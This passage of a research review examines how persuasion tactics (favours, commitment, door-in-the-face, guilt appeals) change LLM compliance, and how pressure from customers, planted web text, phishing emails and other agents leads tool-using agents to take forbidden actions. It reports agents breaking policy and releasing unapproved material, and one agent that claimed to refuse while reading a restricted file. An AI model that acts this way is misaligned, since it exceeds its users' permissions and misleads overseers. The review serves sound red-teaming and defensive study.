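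The researchers now call the 2025 work preliminary. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, interprets the smaller effects in the new study as a sign that newer models are harder to sway. That may be right, but the two studies also used different requests, prompts and scoring, so the drop from 39 points to 16 is a poor measure of how much the models have changed.

### A larger favour against a smaller one

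The 7-point rise for reciprocity measures the effect of putting more effort into a favour, rather than the effect of owing somebody one. In the published example, the user gives the model a set of notes in both versions, but has photographed them in the control and written them out by hand in the other.

In the bakery example, the equivalent test would compare a stranger who forwarded Maria's lost invoice with one who spent an afternoon looking for it. To learn whether the debt itself matters, a researcher would also need a stranger who had done nothing for her.

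The 2025 prompts had the same structure. In both reciprocity pairs, the user claimed to have researched a question for the model, briefly in the control and at length in the treatment. Both versions then reminded the model of this help and asked for help in return, so even the control was a complete obligation appeal. Meincke and colleagues chose this design, predicting more compliance after a large favour than after a small one. But they also cite research in which small gifts made people much more agreeable. If models respond similarly, the small favour in the control may already have had most of the effect, and comparing it with a larger favour would miss that effect.

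The published figures allow a rough comparison with no favour at all, because the control for commitment is a cold baseline.

| Request | No favour | Smaller favour | Larger favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult (2025) | 19% | 12% | 23% |
| Restricted information (2025) | 1% | 85% | 92% |
| Six requests, three models (2026) | 47% | 24% | 31% |

The larger favour raised compliance 7 to 10 points more than the smaller one every time. But compared with no favour, the larger one raised compliance by 4 points for the insult and by more than 90 for the restricted information, and lowered it by 16 points in the 2026 study.

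These gaps can't all be the effect of a debt, because the favour prompts also differ from the bare request in other ways. The 2025 prompts included an earlier exchange and a friendlier lead-in. In the 2026 example, the notes dealt with a subject close to the forbidden one, which may have made the model more likely to refuse. The two studies therefore show that a bigger favour works slightly better than a smaller one, at least in these wordings, but not whether owing something makes a model more compliant than owing nothing. A better experiment would use a favour unrelated to the request and include a version without a favour, keeping the rest of the conversation the same.

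### Commitment and unity

Commitment had the largest effect in both studies. Psychologists call the technique foot-in-the-door. Someone who has agreed to a small request becomes more likely to agree to a bigger one, supposedly because people like to be consistent. In this set-up the model has just helped the user, so any obligation would be the user's.

A model might also comply here for a reason that has little to do with consistency. Its earlier answer stays in the conversation and serves as an example of how to reply to this sort of question. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) notes that the earlier compliance was scripted, and reports that on GPT-5 mini alone the technique raised the share of requests not refused from 32.7% to 65.8%. An experimenter could test this by showing the model the same answer attributed to someone else. If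 compliance rose just as much, a wish to be consistent would be an unlikely explanation.

For Maria, the result suggests watching for strangers who start with small requests. Someone who first gets the agent to send the bakery's price list, then a supplier's name, might get further than someone who opens with a favour. But sharing a price list isn't wrong in itself, and none of these studies tested whether the pattern extends from a model's answers to an agent's actions.

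Unity comes a little closer to obligation, because people generally feel they owe their family more than they owe strangers. According to Knowledge at Wharton, Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with one request 6% of the time when a stranger asked and 66% of the time when a sister asked. But people also tend to feel trust and affection for a sister, and the experiment doesn't separate these from duty. The control prompt may also have widened the gap. It described the asker as a woman the model's character had never seen before, which could have lowered compliance below what it would have been if the prompt hadn't said who was asking.

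### Why the rates do not rank the pressures

Meincke and colleagues warn against reading the first table as a ranking of the principles with obligation last, because the size of each effect depended heavily on how they worded the principle.

The pressures are hard to rank partly because their control rates differ, from 19% for liking to 57% for social proof. A pressure that starts at 57% cannot double compliance. The order also depends on whether the increase is measured in percentage points or relative to the control rate. Commitment added 36 points and unity 22, but unity nearly doubled compliance while commitment raised it by about three quarters. Scarcity added 9 points and liking 7, but liking raised compliance by more than a third and scarcity by a sixth.

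Differences in wording are an even bigger problem. In the 2025 study, the seven control prompts for each request were identical except for the supposedly neutral text around the request. Across those controls, compliance ranged from 2% to 90% for the insult and from 1% to almost 100% for the restricted information. One control included the statement that only 8% of other models had agreed to insult the user, yet the model complied 90% of the time. Changing the figure to 92% raised compliance to 96%, so something else in that prompt evidently mattered far more than the social proof being tested.

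Meincke and colleagues also adjusted the 2025 prompts separately for each principle to avoid rates near 0% or 100%, which makes the effect sizes even harder to compare. Thousands of replies to one pair of prompts give a precise estimate for that pair, but another way of expressing gratitude or debt might give a different result.

### When a model names the tactic

The 2026 study has some bearing on the prediction that noticing a tactic weakens it. The models sometimes identified the pressure in their written reasoning, and one responded to praise by noting that the user was "trying to butter me up". Meincke and Shapiro, who co-wrote the study, told Dolan that compliance rates "plummet" when a model detects a tactic, so they had to make their prompts subtler, for example by making the time pressure less conspicuous so that it would not look artificial.

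This is encouraging for the prediction but is far from a test of it. The authors' page and the interview give no compliance rates for conversations in which the model named the tactic or for those in which it didn't, and the researchers did not randomly assign warnings about the tactics. A model's reasoning can also leave out things that affected its answer, so a tactic may have had an influence even if the reasoning doesn't mention it.

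Jordan tested door-in-the-face, in which someone makes a large request, is refused, and then makes a smaller one. The technique lowered compliance on some models, but none of the 5,400 replies mentioned a persuasion tactic, so the drop doesn't prove that those models detected one.

The 16-point average comes partly from prompts that the researchers had rewritten to be harder to notice. A guilt appeal in which a stranger emails the agent, describes their suffering, blames the agent and demands a deleted file is much more obvious, so it might work less well than the average suggests.

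### The "parahuman" reading

Meincke and colleagues call the models' behaviour "parahuman", meaning it closely mimics human motivation and behaviour. They do not claim that models feel anything. They argue that a model may act "as if" it were embarrassed or wanted to fit in because it learned from huge amounts of text in which people return favours, defer to experts and keep their commitments, and because human raters then rewarded it for being polite and cooperative. If they are right, guilt appeals should work too, but they did not test them.

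The 2026 results support them, because every pressure raised average compliance on every model even though three companies had trained the models separately. Meincke and Shapiro also told Dolan that models are more likely to do something if a survey of people recommends it, but that a survey of AIs has no effect. One would expect this if the models had picked up the human habit of following other people.

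Similar evidence comes from medicine. *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions* covers more than ten million decisions by language models under pressures modelled on Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which people obeyed orders to give what they thought were electric shocks. Harmful compliance was highest when the prompt invoked authority or transferred responsibility away from the model, and lowest with control prompts, though the differences were small. Transferring responsibility is close to the opposite of a guilt appeal, so blaming a model might make it less compliant, as the human findings on explicit blame would suggest. The study did not test blame.

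All this evidence concerns the direction of the effect, and a shared direction is the loosest way models could resemble people. The sizes matched poorly. In 2025, Meincke and colleagues put the effects on models at roughly ten times those typical of social science experiments. They also did not vary the conditions that change how people respond to guilt, such as responsibility for the harm or the chance to repair it.

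Role-play could also explain some of the results. In four of the seven published examples from 2026, including the one with the sister, the model was asked to play a student. A model that is good at playing people should make its character respond to a sister as a person would. Maria's agent answers email as itself, so the same appeal might have less effect on it.

Using the same requests on every model, Jordan found that door-in-the-face (making a large request first, then a smaller one) raised compliance on four Claude models but lowered it on a fifth and on the leading OpenAI and Google models he tested. This is the strongest evidence against a general tendency for models to respond to social pressure as people do.

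## A replication of door-in-the-face on nine models

A stranger using door-in-the-face might ask Maria's agent to delete her whole tax folder and then, after it refuses, to delete just the one spreadsheet. This isn't a guilt appeal, because the stranger doesn't have to blame anyone or describe any suffering. But guilt may be part of why the technique works on people, who may agree to the smaller request to make up for refusing the larger one.

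Robert Cialdini and colleagues introduced the technique in 1975. They asked students to take boys from a juvenile detention centre to the zoo for two hours, and 16.7% agreed. Among students who had first refused to volunteer at the centre for two hours a week over two years, 50.0% agreed to the zoo trip. Jordan made the same kind of comparison with nine language models.

### Why people give in after refusing

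In Cialdini's explanation, the person asking has backed down, so the other person feels obliged to make a concession in return. Miller, Seligman and colleagues (1976), in *Perceptual contrast versus reciprocal concession as mediators of induced compliance*, compared this with a simpler explanation, that a small request looks smaller next to a huge one. Tusing and Dillard (2000), in *The psychological reality of the door-in-the-face*, asked whether people see the exchange as bargaining or as a request for help. In the second case, refusing may remind them that they ought to help people in need.

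O'Keefe and Figgé proposed in 1997 that refusing a worthy request makes people feel guilty, and that they agree to the smaller request to feel better. This would explain why the technique works better for charities than for businesses, since few people feel guilty about turning down a salesman. It would also explain why the technique stops working after a delay, as Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon (1984) reported in *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*. In a 1975 telephone experiment by Cann, Sherman and Elkes, 62% of people agreed to hand out road safety brochures when that was the only request. Nearly 90% agreed just after refusing a bigger favour, but only half agreed when the second call came seven to ten days later. Guilt could easily fade in a week, whereas people often return favours after years.

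Direct tests of the guilt account have had mixed results. In O'Keefe and Figgé's 1999 experiments, people felt guiltier after refusing a request for a good cause than after refusing one that helped nobody in need. However, agreeing to the second request did not reduce their guilt as predicted. A further experiment suggested that people may agree because they expect to feel less guilty, even if they then don't. Millar's 2002 experiment tested both the guilt that a refusal causes and the relief that the second request offers. Jordan counts it as partial support for the guilt account.

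Terrier, Joule and Marfaing (2011), in *Requester's Acceptance and Non-Acceptance of the Refusal of the Initial Request*, varied how acceptable a refusal seemed. An experimenter asked 168 women at a French university to volunteer for a charity every weekend for a year. When they refused, the experimenter asked them to volunteer for a single Saturday instead. With some of them, the experimenter added to the first request that they understood why some people couldn't accept. With others, the experimenter said they found this hard to understand.

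| What the student heard | Agreed to one Saturday |
|---|---|
| Only the small request | 28.6% |
| Large request, then small request | 52.4% |
| Large request with an excuse for refusing, then small request | 31.0% |
| Large request with disapproval of refusing, then small request | 73.8% |

Excusing the refusal removed nearly all of the gain, and disapproving of the refusal roughly doubled it. Contrast doesn't easily explain this, because the two requests were the same size in all three versions. Guilt could explain it, but as Terrier and colleagues point out, a wish to look good to the experimenter could explain it just as well, and they didn't ask the students how guilty they felt. They also recorded only promises and didn't report who turned up.

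The disapproving remark is close to a guilt appeal. Gueguen (2024), in *Guilt Cues Enhance the Door-on-the-Face Technique*, tested a more explicit one on people in the street. After refusing to volunteer each weekend through the winter, some people heard a guilt-laden argument about people's altruism before being asked to buy raffle tickets. Those people bought tickets more often than people who heard both requests without the argument. Guilt can therefore strengthen the technique in people, whether or not it causes the basic effect.

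The size of the concession may help to separate guilt from obligation. If people agree because they feel obliged to return a concession, a larger concession should produce more agreement. O'Keefe and Figgé's guilt account gives no reason to expect this. Some earlier reviews found no such relationship, but *Is the Door-in-the-Face a Concession?* (2017) reports three studies in which larger concessions went with larger effects (correlations from .35 to .68), which favours obligation. Several of these explanations could be true at once, and nobody has settled how much each contributes.

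### The size of the effect in people

Genschow, Westfal and colleagues (2021), in *Does social psychology persist over half a century?*, repeated one of the 1975 experiments in Germany. They made the original requests to 410 people on the Cologne campus, compared with 72 in the American study, according to their account for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, *Do Social Psychology Findings Persist Over Time*. The paper's main table, which a reader copied into notes on Hypothes.is (2021), shows that 51.3% agreed to the zoo trip after refusing the larger request and 37.9% when it was the only request. In another group, which first heard a different request of equal size, 29.6% agreed. Asking twice therefore isn't enough, and the second request has to be smaller than the first.

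Genschow and colleagues repeated a different experiment from the famous one. The original figures for that experiment were 54.1% and 33.3%, a gap of 21 points, while the gap in the replication was 13 points. An online atlas of replications, FORRT's *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance*, lists no other attempt to repeat the 1975 study.

Averages across the whole literature are even smaller. Jordan cites reviews with correlations from about .07 to .15. If 20% of people agree to a direct request, correlations in that range would mean that 26% to 33% agree after refusing a larger one. The latest review, Feeley's *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025), found a correlation of .14 for what people said they would do and .08 for what they did.

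Under some conditions the technique lowers compliance. UT Austin News' *Popular 'Door-in-the-Face' Persuasion Strategy Can Sometimes Backfire, Study Shows* (2013) describes research that found this effect in people who think more abstractly. Magdalena Paska also found it in a 2002 experiment with a request most people would consider wrong. She asked drivers in a supermarket car park to sign a petition against parking spaces for disabled people. When she simply asked, 37.5% signed. When she first asked drivers to collect signatures, all of them refused, and only 12.5% then signed. A request to delete someone's tax records is more like that petition than like a trip to the zoo, because most people would consider it wrong too.

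### The same questions put to nine models

Jordan's test uses 60 questions that ask for a negative opinion about a kind of institution, such as which advertising agency does least about its known problems. In the small request, the user asks for one name and makes clear that an opinion is enough. In the large one, the user asks the model to rank every agency, state that the ranking is objectively correct, and say that anyone who disagrees is a fool or brainwashed.

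Every conversation ended with the small request in exactly the same words. Jordan changed only what came before it:

- nothing, which gives the cold baseline;
- the large version of the same question, which the model normally refused;
- a harmless factual question on the same subject, which it answered;
- the large version of a question on some other subject, which it normally refused.

Jordan ran each question ten times under each condition on each model. Two judge models, from companies other than the tested model's maker, saw only the final request and the reply. He counted a reply as compliance only if both judges did. He also labelled 100 replies without seeing the judges' verdicts, and his labels matched theirs in 91% of the cases where the two judges agreed.

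| Model | Asked directly | After the larger request | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 65.8% | +36.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 32.3% | +25.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 37.0% | +16.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 17.3% | +13.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 51.2% | +5.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 12.0% | −2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8% | 43.3% | −15.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 13.8% | −16.0 |
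| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 1.7% | −23.0 |

The changes for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash could easily be chance, and the other seven are statistically significant. The average change across all nine models is a rise of 4.6 points, which is close to the modest human effect, but this average combines a large rise on one model with a near-total collapse on another.

The split between models follows company and model family more closely than it follows the questions or general ability, although Haiku 4.5 goes against the other Claude models. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro complied at similar rates when asked directly, but on 29 of the same 60 questions door-in-the-face raised Opus 5's compliance and lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's, and on none did it do the reverse. General ability doesn't explain the split either, since Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.5 but shows a smaller gain.

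Opus 5 had the largest gain, but it clearly refused the large request only 57.5% of the time. In many of the other conversations it gave part or all of the ranking, and it then almost always answered the small question too. Those conversations are closer to foot-in-the-door than to door-in-the-face. Genschow and colleagues dealt with the same problem by excluding people who agreed to the large request.

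After a clear refusal, Opus 5 answered the small question 42.3% of the time, 13 points above the 29.3% baseline. That difference probably understates the gain, because the questions it clearly refused in their large form were harder to begin with. When Jordan compared each question with its own baseline, the gain after clear refusals was 33.7 points, or 27.0 when questions with more refusals were given more weight. Selecting conversations by the model's response can introduce bias, so neither figure is exact, but most of the gain seems to be real.

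### Why the baseline matters

Answering a harmless question first made all nine models less willing to give the opinion, by 17.8 points on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 24.7% to 0.7%, and Haiku 4.5's from 29.8% to 0.3%. Using the harmless question as the baseline, rather than no question, would therefore have produced the wrong answer, even though it matches the door-in-the-face condition in giving the model an earlier turn.

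Against that lower baseline, door-in-the-face would have seemed to raise compliance on every model. Gemini 3.1 Pro's compliance, for example, would have risen from 0.7% to 1.7%, although asking directly for its opinion worked far better. Jordan doesn't establish why the harmless question had this effect. It may have set up a factual conversation in which an opinion seemed out of place. With questions from public benchmarks, the harmless opening made little difference or raised compliance slightly.

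An agent that has been answering Maria's email all morning has many earlier turns in its context, so its baseline should be the bare request sent after those turns.

Comparison with a cold baseline can't show which part of the technique caused the effect, however. To find that out, Jordan used the refusals on unrelated subjects. He compared them with a new run of the other conditions, which gave almost the same main results as before (Opus 5 went from 27.2% to 65.5%).

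| Model | Unrelated refusal, compared with asking directly | Related refusal, compared with an unrelated one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | +16.8 | +21.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +10.7 | +16.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.3 | +14.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −6.5 | +22.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −11.8 | +8.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | −12.8 | +16.7 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | −23.8 | +5.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −25.8 | +0.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −30.5 | +12.3 |

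Every figure in the last column is positive, though the figures for GPT-5.6 sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro are not statistically significant. Moving from a larger request to a smaller related one therefore seems to make most models more willing to comply, as it does with people. The models differ mainly in how they respond to having just refused something. A refusal makes Haiku 4.5 so much less willing that the concession can't make up for it, while on Opus 5 the two effects add together.

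### When the smaller request is still forbidden

Jordan also tried the technique on requests that six of the models had refused in public benchmarks. He kept those that a model sometimes refused and sometimes granted, which left 399 model-request pairs. No model showed a significant gain. Opus 5, which had gained 36.5 points on the opinion questions, lost 13.3 points on these requests, but it was tested on only 30 of them, so the true change could be anything from a 33-point loss to a 7-point gain.

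Most of the benchmark requests asked for something a person could use, such as instructions, code or a message to send, while the opinion questions asked only for a judgement. Jordan had models rewrite 265 of the refused requests to ask for an explanation of the same topic, and the models then answered 263 of them every time. The rewritten requests didn't follow a refusal in the same conversation, so they don't test door-in-the-face. They suggest that whether these models refuse depends more on the kind of output the user wants than on the topic.

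His explanation is that a model tends to stay consistent with what it has just written, so its response to the second request depends on how much its refusal covered. When Opus 5 declined an opinion question, it usually objected that it would be guessing. A model that won't call a ranking objectively correct can still offer a guess, labelled as one, without contradicting itself. But a model that has refused to write harmful instructions would contradict itself by writing a shorter set. This resembles the commitment effect Meincke and colleagues found, where a model that had granted one request became more likely to grant the next.

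The explanation fits the results, but Jordan hasn't tested it properly. He predicted that Opus 5 would give way where it had objected to guessing and hold firm where it had objected that the request itself was wrong. Two model-based coders put none of the 60 opinion questions clearly in the second group, so he couldn't compare the two. The benchmark requests also differ from the opinion questions in many other ways. Among benchmark requests that asked only for an explanation or a view, the average gain was 6.4 points, with an interval from -4.6 to 17.7.

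A general reluctance after refusing could explain the backfires in Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, since both also became much less willing after an unrelated refusal, when nobody was offering them a concession. Suspicion is another possible reason, because people trust a negotiator less once they spot the tactic, but no reply mentioned one.

If Jordan is right, an agent that has refused to give the stranger the whole tax folder should also refuse to give them one spreadsheet, because the spreadsheet is part of what it has just refused to share. Paska's drivers would lead us to expect the same. His study can't confirm this because the models had no tools and no principal to harm, and could do nothing worse than name an advertising agency.

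The main results also come from one type of question, written largely by models and chosen because Opus 5 sometimes refused it. Jordan worked alone. The companies can change eight of the nine models without notice, so the figures for those eight describe them as they were in August 2026. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave opposite results, and the effects are too large for small changes in the questions or scoring to remove, but another type of request could divide the models differently.

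### Could guilt explain the pattern?

If refusing made a model act like a guilty person, it should become more helpful to the user it refused, even on another subject. Cryder and colleagues found that people who feel guilty direct their generosity towards the person they wronged, and here the same user makes both requests. The effect might be stronger when the second request is related to the first, because granting it comes closer to giving the user what they wanted.

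Opus 5 and Opus 4.5 fit the guilt account. Refusing an unrelated request produced roughly 40% of their total gain, and the related concession produced the rest. The other seven models fit the guilt account poorly. Refusing an unrelated request had no clear effect on Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and it made the remaining five significantly less willing to help. A guilt account would have to assume that something stronger, such as consistency, outweighs guilt in those models, but Jordan's data show no sign of guilt in them.

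Even for the two Opus models, guilt isn't the obvious explanation. People feel guilty mostly about refusing good causes, and asking a model to call strangers fools doesn't serve one. Jordan suggests instead that a modest request looks reasonable by contrast with an extreme one. These models may also have learned to offer something else when they refuse. Opus 5 ended 90.1% of its refusals of the large request with such an offer, compared with 66.2% for Haiku 4.5. But the offers don't seem to cause the later compliance, because they didn't help predict it once Jordan controlled for the type of request and whether the model had really refused the larger one.

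The French experiment would be easy to repeat on Opus 5. After the model refuses the large request, the user could excuse the refusal, express disappointment or make no comment, and then ask the same small question. If contrast explains the effect, the model should agree equally often in all three cases, since the requests stay the same size. If an excuse removed the gain in compliance and disappointment increased it, the model would be responding to the user's disapproval as the students did. That result could still come from a learned habit of pleasing the user rather than from guilt, but the experiment would be a much closer test of guilt than any of Jordan's four conditions.

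## Controlled tests on agents that use tools

Jordan's models could only write replies. An agent with tools can cancel a booking, open a file or publish a notice, and researchers can check what it did in the log of its tool calls, which is better evidence than its reply. In one episode from *Same Intent, Different Actions* (2026), an agent running the small open model Qwen3-8B said it couldn't carry out a request. An experimenter who scored only the reply would have recorded a refusal, but the log showed that the agent had read a restricted file without the required approval.

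Pressure on an agent can also come from more sources, such as a customer, an email, a web page or another agent. A customer can keep arguing after the agent refuses, but the agent usually reads a web page only once.

None of the experiments below isolates guilt. In one, simulated customers made an emotional appeal that mixed several pressures. In a second, one agent reminded another of an earlier agreement, which is an appeal to obligation. The rest used broader kinds of pressure.

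### Customers who want an exception

In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) measured how often customers could get a customer-service agent to break its company's rules. They adapted τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service jobs in which the agent has a written policy and tools for changing bookings. They kept 20 airline tasks in which the customer wants something the policy forbids, such as cancelling a non-refundable ticket. A language model played the customer, and an attempt succeeded only if the agent made the forbidden change.

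The table shows the results when GPT-4o, a model from 2024, played both the customer and the agent, with four runs of each task.

| Customer's approach | Runs with a forbidden action | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 34 of 80 | 42.5% |
| A well-known role-play jailbreak | 28 of 80 | 35.0% |
| Repeated insistence | 38 of 80 | 47.5% |
| A fake notice cancelling the policy | 38 of 80 | 47.5% |
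| Emotional appeal | 40 of 80 | 50.0% |
| Arguments built around the policy | 56 of 80 | 70.0% |

The emotional appeal succeeded in six more runs than the plain request, out of 80 runs each, a rise of 7.5 percentage points. The 95% interval for that rise is about −8 to 23 points, so the appeal may have had a large effect, no effect or a small negative one. The interval is approximate because the runs repeat the same 20 tasks and aren't independent. Plain requests led to at least one forbidden action in 12 of the 20 tasks, and emotional appeals in 13.

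The appeal wasn't purely about guilt either. The customer expressed frustration, distress or urgency, and if the agent resisted, acted offended and accused it of being unhelpful. That accusation resembles blame, but the customer wasn't instructed to claim that the agent had harmed anyone.

Insistence alone produced only two fewer successes than emotional appeals. It is a fairer comparison than the plain customer because Nakash and colleagues told every customer with an assigned tactic to get their way whatever the rules. The plain customer came from τ-bench, which assumes that customers aren't trying to manipulate anyone. The data therefore can't show that emotion added anything to persistence.

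The arguments built around the policy beat the emotional appeal by 20 points (95% interval about 5 to 35). The customers who made these arguments knew the rules and made false claims that, if true, would have made their requests acceptable. An agent that believes such a customer is applying its rules to false information, which is different from giving in to distress. This suggests that a stranger who falsely says Maria approved the deletion may be more dangerous to her than one who says the agent hurt them.

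The agent also broke its rules in 42.5% of runs when nobody used a tactic. That baseline depends heavily on the setting. In 30 retail tasks that required GPT-4o to authenticate customers before acting, it broke that rule in none of 120 runs with plain requests and in 3 of 120 with policy-based arguments. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (Zhang, 2025) also found airlines unusually easy to exploit. Attempts to win undeserved benefits succeeded about 56% of the time against airline support and about 2% against a second-hand marketplace. However, Zhang's models had no tools, and Zhang scored only their first replies, using two of the tested models as judges.

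Nakash and colleagues tried several ways to make five agents follow the policy. Repeating the relevant rules before each of the agent's turns cut the success rate of plain requests from about 50% to 34%, and that of policy-based arguments from about 68% to 51%. Telling the agents that the policy outranked the customer made almost no difference to plain requests. The team didn't try these defences against the emotional appeal.

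### Newer customer-service agents

*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash, as retail agents with 33 tools. The simulated customers didn't know the company's policy. No version of the test used guilt alone. In the main version, each customer had a plausible story and a list of tactics to try when the agent refused, such as urgency, claims of authority, complaints about inconvenience and demands for a manager.

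An agent failed if it did something forbidden or if it didn't complete the legitimate request that many customers made after giving up on the forbidden one. Scoring agents this way avoids rewarding one that becomes suspicious, refuses everything and ignores justified complaints, but the failure rates therefore overstate how often agents gave in. The table averages the published rates across the six agents.

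| Customer's approach | Average failure rate |
|---|---|
| Plain request | 20.5% |
| Gradual escalation from a harmless topic | 20.3% |
| Logical argument | 21.0% |
| Foot-in-the-door | 25.2% |
| A story with a changing mix of tactics | 39.3% |
| The same kind of mix after an unrelated, legitimate task | 56.3% |

Every agent failed more often when customers used the mix of tactics than when they made plain requests. Failure rates with the mix ranged from 28.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 48.4% for Mistral Large 3, compared with 11.8% to 28.8% for plain requests. Newer agents therefore still give in to determined customers, though it isn't clear which part of the mix is responsible. Logical argument on its own had almost no effect.

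Foot-in-the-door added fewer than 5 points, while the similar commitment technique added 36 in the chat experiments by Meincke and colleagues. Part of the difference may be that Meincke and colleagues scripted the model's earlier compliance, whereas these customers had to obtain it themselves.

The last row conflicts with another chat result, in which answering a harmless question first made the models Jordan tested 17.8 points less willing to give an opinion. Here, completing an unrelated task for the customer first made agents 17 points more likely to fail. Hashemi Rad and colleagues attribute this to trust built up during the first task.

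Repeating the policy just before the forbidden request made no difference to the two agents tested, so forgetting the rules is an unlikely cause of the failures. On another pair of agents, conversations of similar length without the earlier task led to fewer failures (39.9% compared with 57.2%), so length alone doesn't explain them.

Indebtedness can't explain the effect, since the agent had helped the customer and not the other way round. The effect is another reason to include any earlier conversation in the baseline.

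Two defences that check each tool call before it takes effect reduced failures modestly. A set of fixed rules lowered the average failure rate by 8.4 points and a second language model lowered it by 9.4, leaving it at about 30% in both cases. The fixed rules preserved more of the agents' ability to handle legitimate requests.

### Text planted on web pages

An agent browsing the web may read text that an attacker has put in a review, a profile or a calendar entry. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 18 ordinary tasks on copies of six popular websites and planted text containing a button or link. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked the button or link and left for the attacker's site. Across six models, attacks succeeded in 948 of 3,780 runs (25%). The rate ranged from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1.

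Each planted text used one of the seven principles that Meincke and colleagues tested on chat models. Korgul and colleagues report how many successes came from each principle. Dividing those counts by the 540 runs per principle gives the following success rates.

| Principle | Successes in 540 runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Social proof | 172 | 31.9% |
| Consistency (commitment) | 170 | 31.5% |
| Reciprocity | 134 | 24.8% |
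| Scarcity | 130 | 24.1% |
| Authority | 130 | 24.1% |
| Liking | 113 | 20.9% |
| Unity | 99 | 18.3% |

Of the principles tested, reciprocity is the one that appeals to obligation. It succeeded 24.8% of the time, but the experiment had no version without persuasion, so the results can rank the principles against each other but can't show how much of that rate comes from reciprocity. If a button without persuasion had succeeded 5% of the time, reciprocity would have added about 20 points, but if that button had succeeded 30% of the time, reciprocity would have lowered the rate.

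Even the ranking may not hold elsewhere, since unity came last here but had the second-largest effect in the 2026 chat experiment. Every planted text also contained one of five technical tricks for manipulating language models. The success rate was lowest (14.6%) for direct orders to ignore earlier instructions and highest (30.7%) for a fixed string of text added at the end. That difference was larger than the one between the principles.

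Whether the planted text came with a button or a link mattered even more. In a separate comparison on the email site, Korgul and colleagues tested 35 planted texts in two versions, one with a button and one with a link. Gemini 2.5 Flash clicked 66% of the buttons and 9% of the links, and the other two models tested clicked 46% and 6%. The seven principles don't include guilt or confirmshaming, which means wording a "no" button so that choosing it feels shameful. A test of either would need to vary the wording without changing the form of the button.

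Small changes that tied the text to the agent's current job also had a large effect. On one calendar task, replacing generic phrases with references to the event raised the number of successes from 7 to 39 in 210 runs. The agents seemed more likely to follow text that looked like part of their work.

### Emails that agents miss and emails they obey

Tests on email show a similar pattern. In *AgentPhishing*, Tan, Li and Zhao (2026) gave inbox agents messages that asked for secrets or tried to get them to click a link. They counted a message as detected if the agent reported, archived or ignored it, or unsubscribed from the sender. They counted it as obeyed if the agent chose to click the link or provide the information, or drafted an unsafe reply. The agents chose actions but didn't carry them out, so this test is less direct than one based on tool logs.

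Six agents detected every phishing email in a sample from older public collections and obeyed none. But of 180 new emails adapted to the agents' weaknesses, they failed to detect 51 and obeyed 21. The difference between those figures matters for guilt appeals too, because an agent can fail to recognise a manipulative message and still not obey it.

Another model then rated how strongly each email used six of the principles. The table shows how the presence of four of these principles correlated with each outcome. A positive number means the agents did worse.

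| Framing | Undetected | Obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment and consistency | +.24 | +.14 |
| Liking | +.19 | .00 |
| Authority | −.15 | not given |
| Scarcity and urgency | −.20 | −.15 |

With 180 emails, a correlation smaller than about .15 could easily be due to chance. The link between commitment and emails going undetected is therefore fairly reliable, but the link between commitment and agents obeying the emails isn't. Friendly emails were harder to detect, yet the agents obeyed them no more often than other emails. Urgency seems to have made agents more careful.

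The commitment emails presented the request as part of a job already under way or as something the agent's user had agreed to. The user's agreement implies an obligation, but a request that is part of an ongoing job may work just because it looks routine. Tan and colleagues didn't separate the two.

Rewriting the emails sent to two agents tested whether the framing caused the difference. GPT-5.4 detected 25% of the original emails, 58% when the commitment framing was removed, and 100% when authority and urgency replaced it. It obeyed 17% of the originals and none of the rewritten emails. Gemini 3.5 Flash detected 67%, 92% and 100%, in the same order, and obeyed 8%, 8% and none. These rates all match multiples of one-twelfth, which suggests about a dozen emails in each condition, so only the larger differences mean much.

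Agents also varied so much that an average would describe few of them well. In a comparison across six sets of adapted attacks, Claude Sonnet 5 detected every email and obeyed none. But of nine other agents that received a general-purpose version of the attacks, four detected fewer than 10% of the emails and obeyed more than 45%.

### An agent reminded of an earlier agreement

*Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) contains the most direct test of obligation on agents. In it, an agent agrees to help prepare a short, fact-checked brief about an event or a resource. A second agent then asks it to release the brief outside the organisation, which the first agent's user hasn't approved. The earlier agreement, the request and the user's permissions are the same in both versions of the test, but in one the second agent also cites the agreement as a reason to release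 the brief.

The first agent tried to release the brief in 26 of 60 runs without the reminder and in 58 of 60 with it, a rise of 53 percentage points (95% interval 42 to 65). The reminder turned acceptable behaviour into an unauthorised request in 32 of the 60 matched pairs and never did the reverse. The agent still got the facts in the brief right, so its mistake was about what it had permission to do.

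This effect is much bigger than the 7-point difference between a larger and a smaller favour in the chat experiments, but the wording of the messages makes it harder to interpret. In the version without the reminder, the second agent asked for the follow-up to be judged on its merits. The reminder replaced that sentence, so the 53 points may partly come from removing the request. In the example that Boots publishes, the reminder also includes a statement that the agreement supports the release, which an agent might take as information about what it is allowed to do rather than as a call to keep its word.

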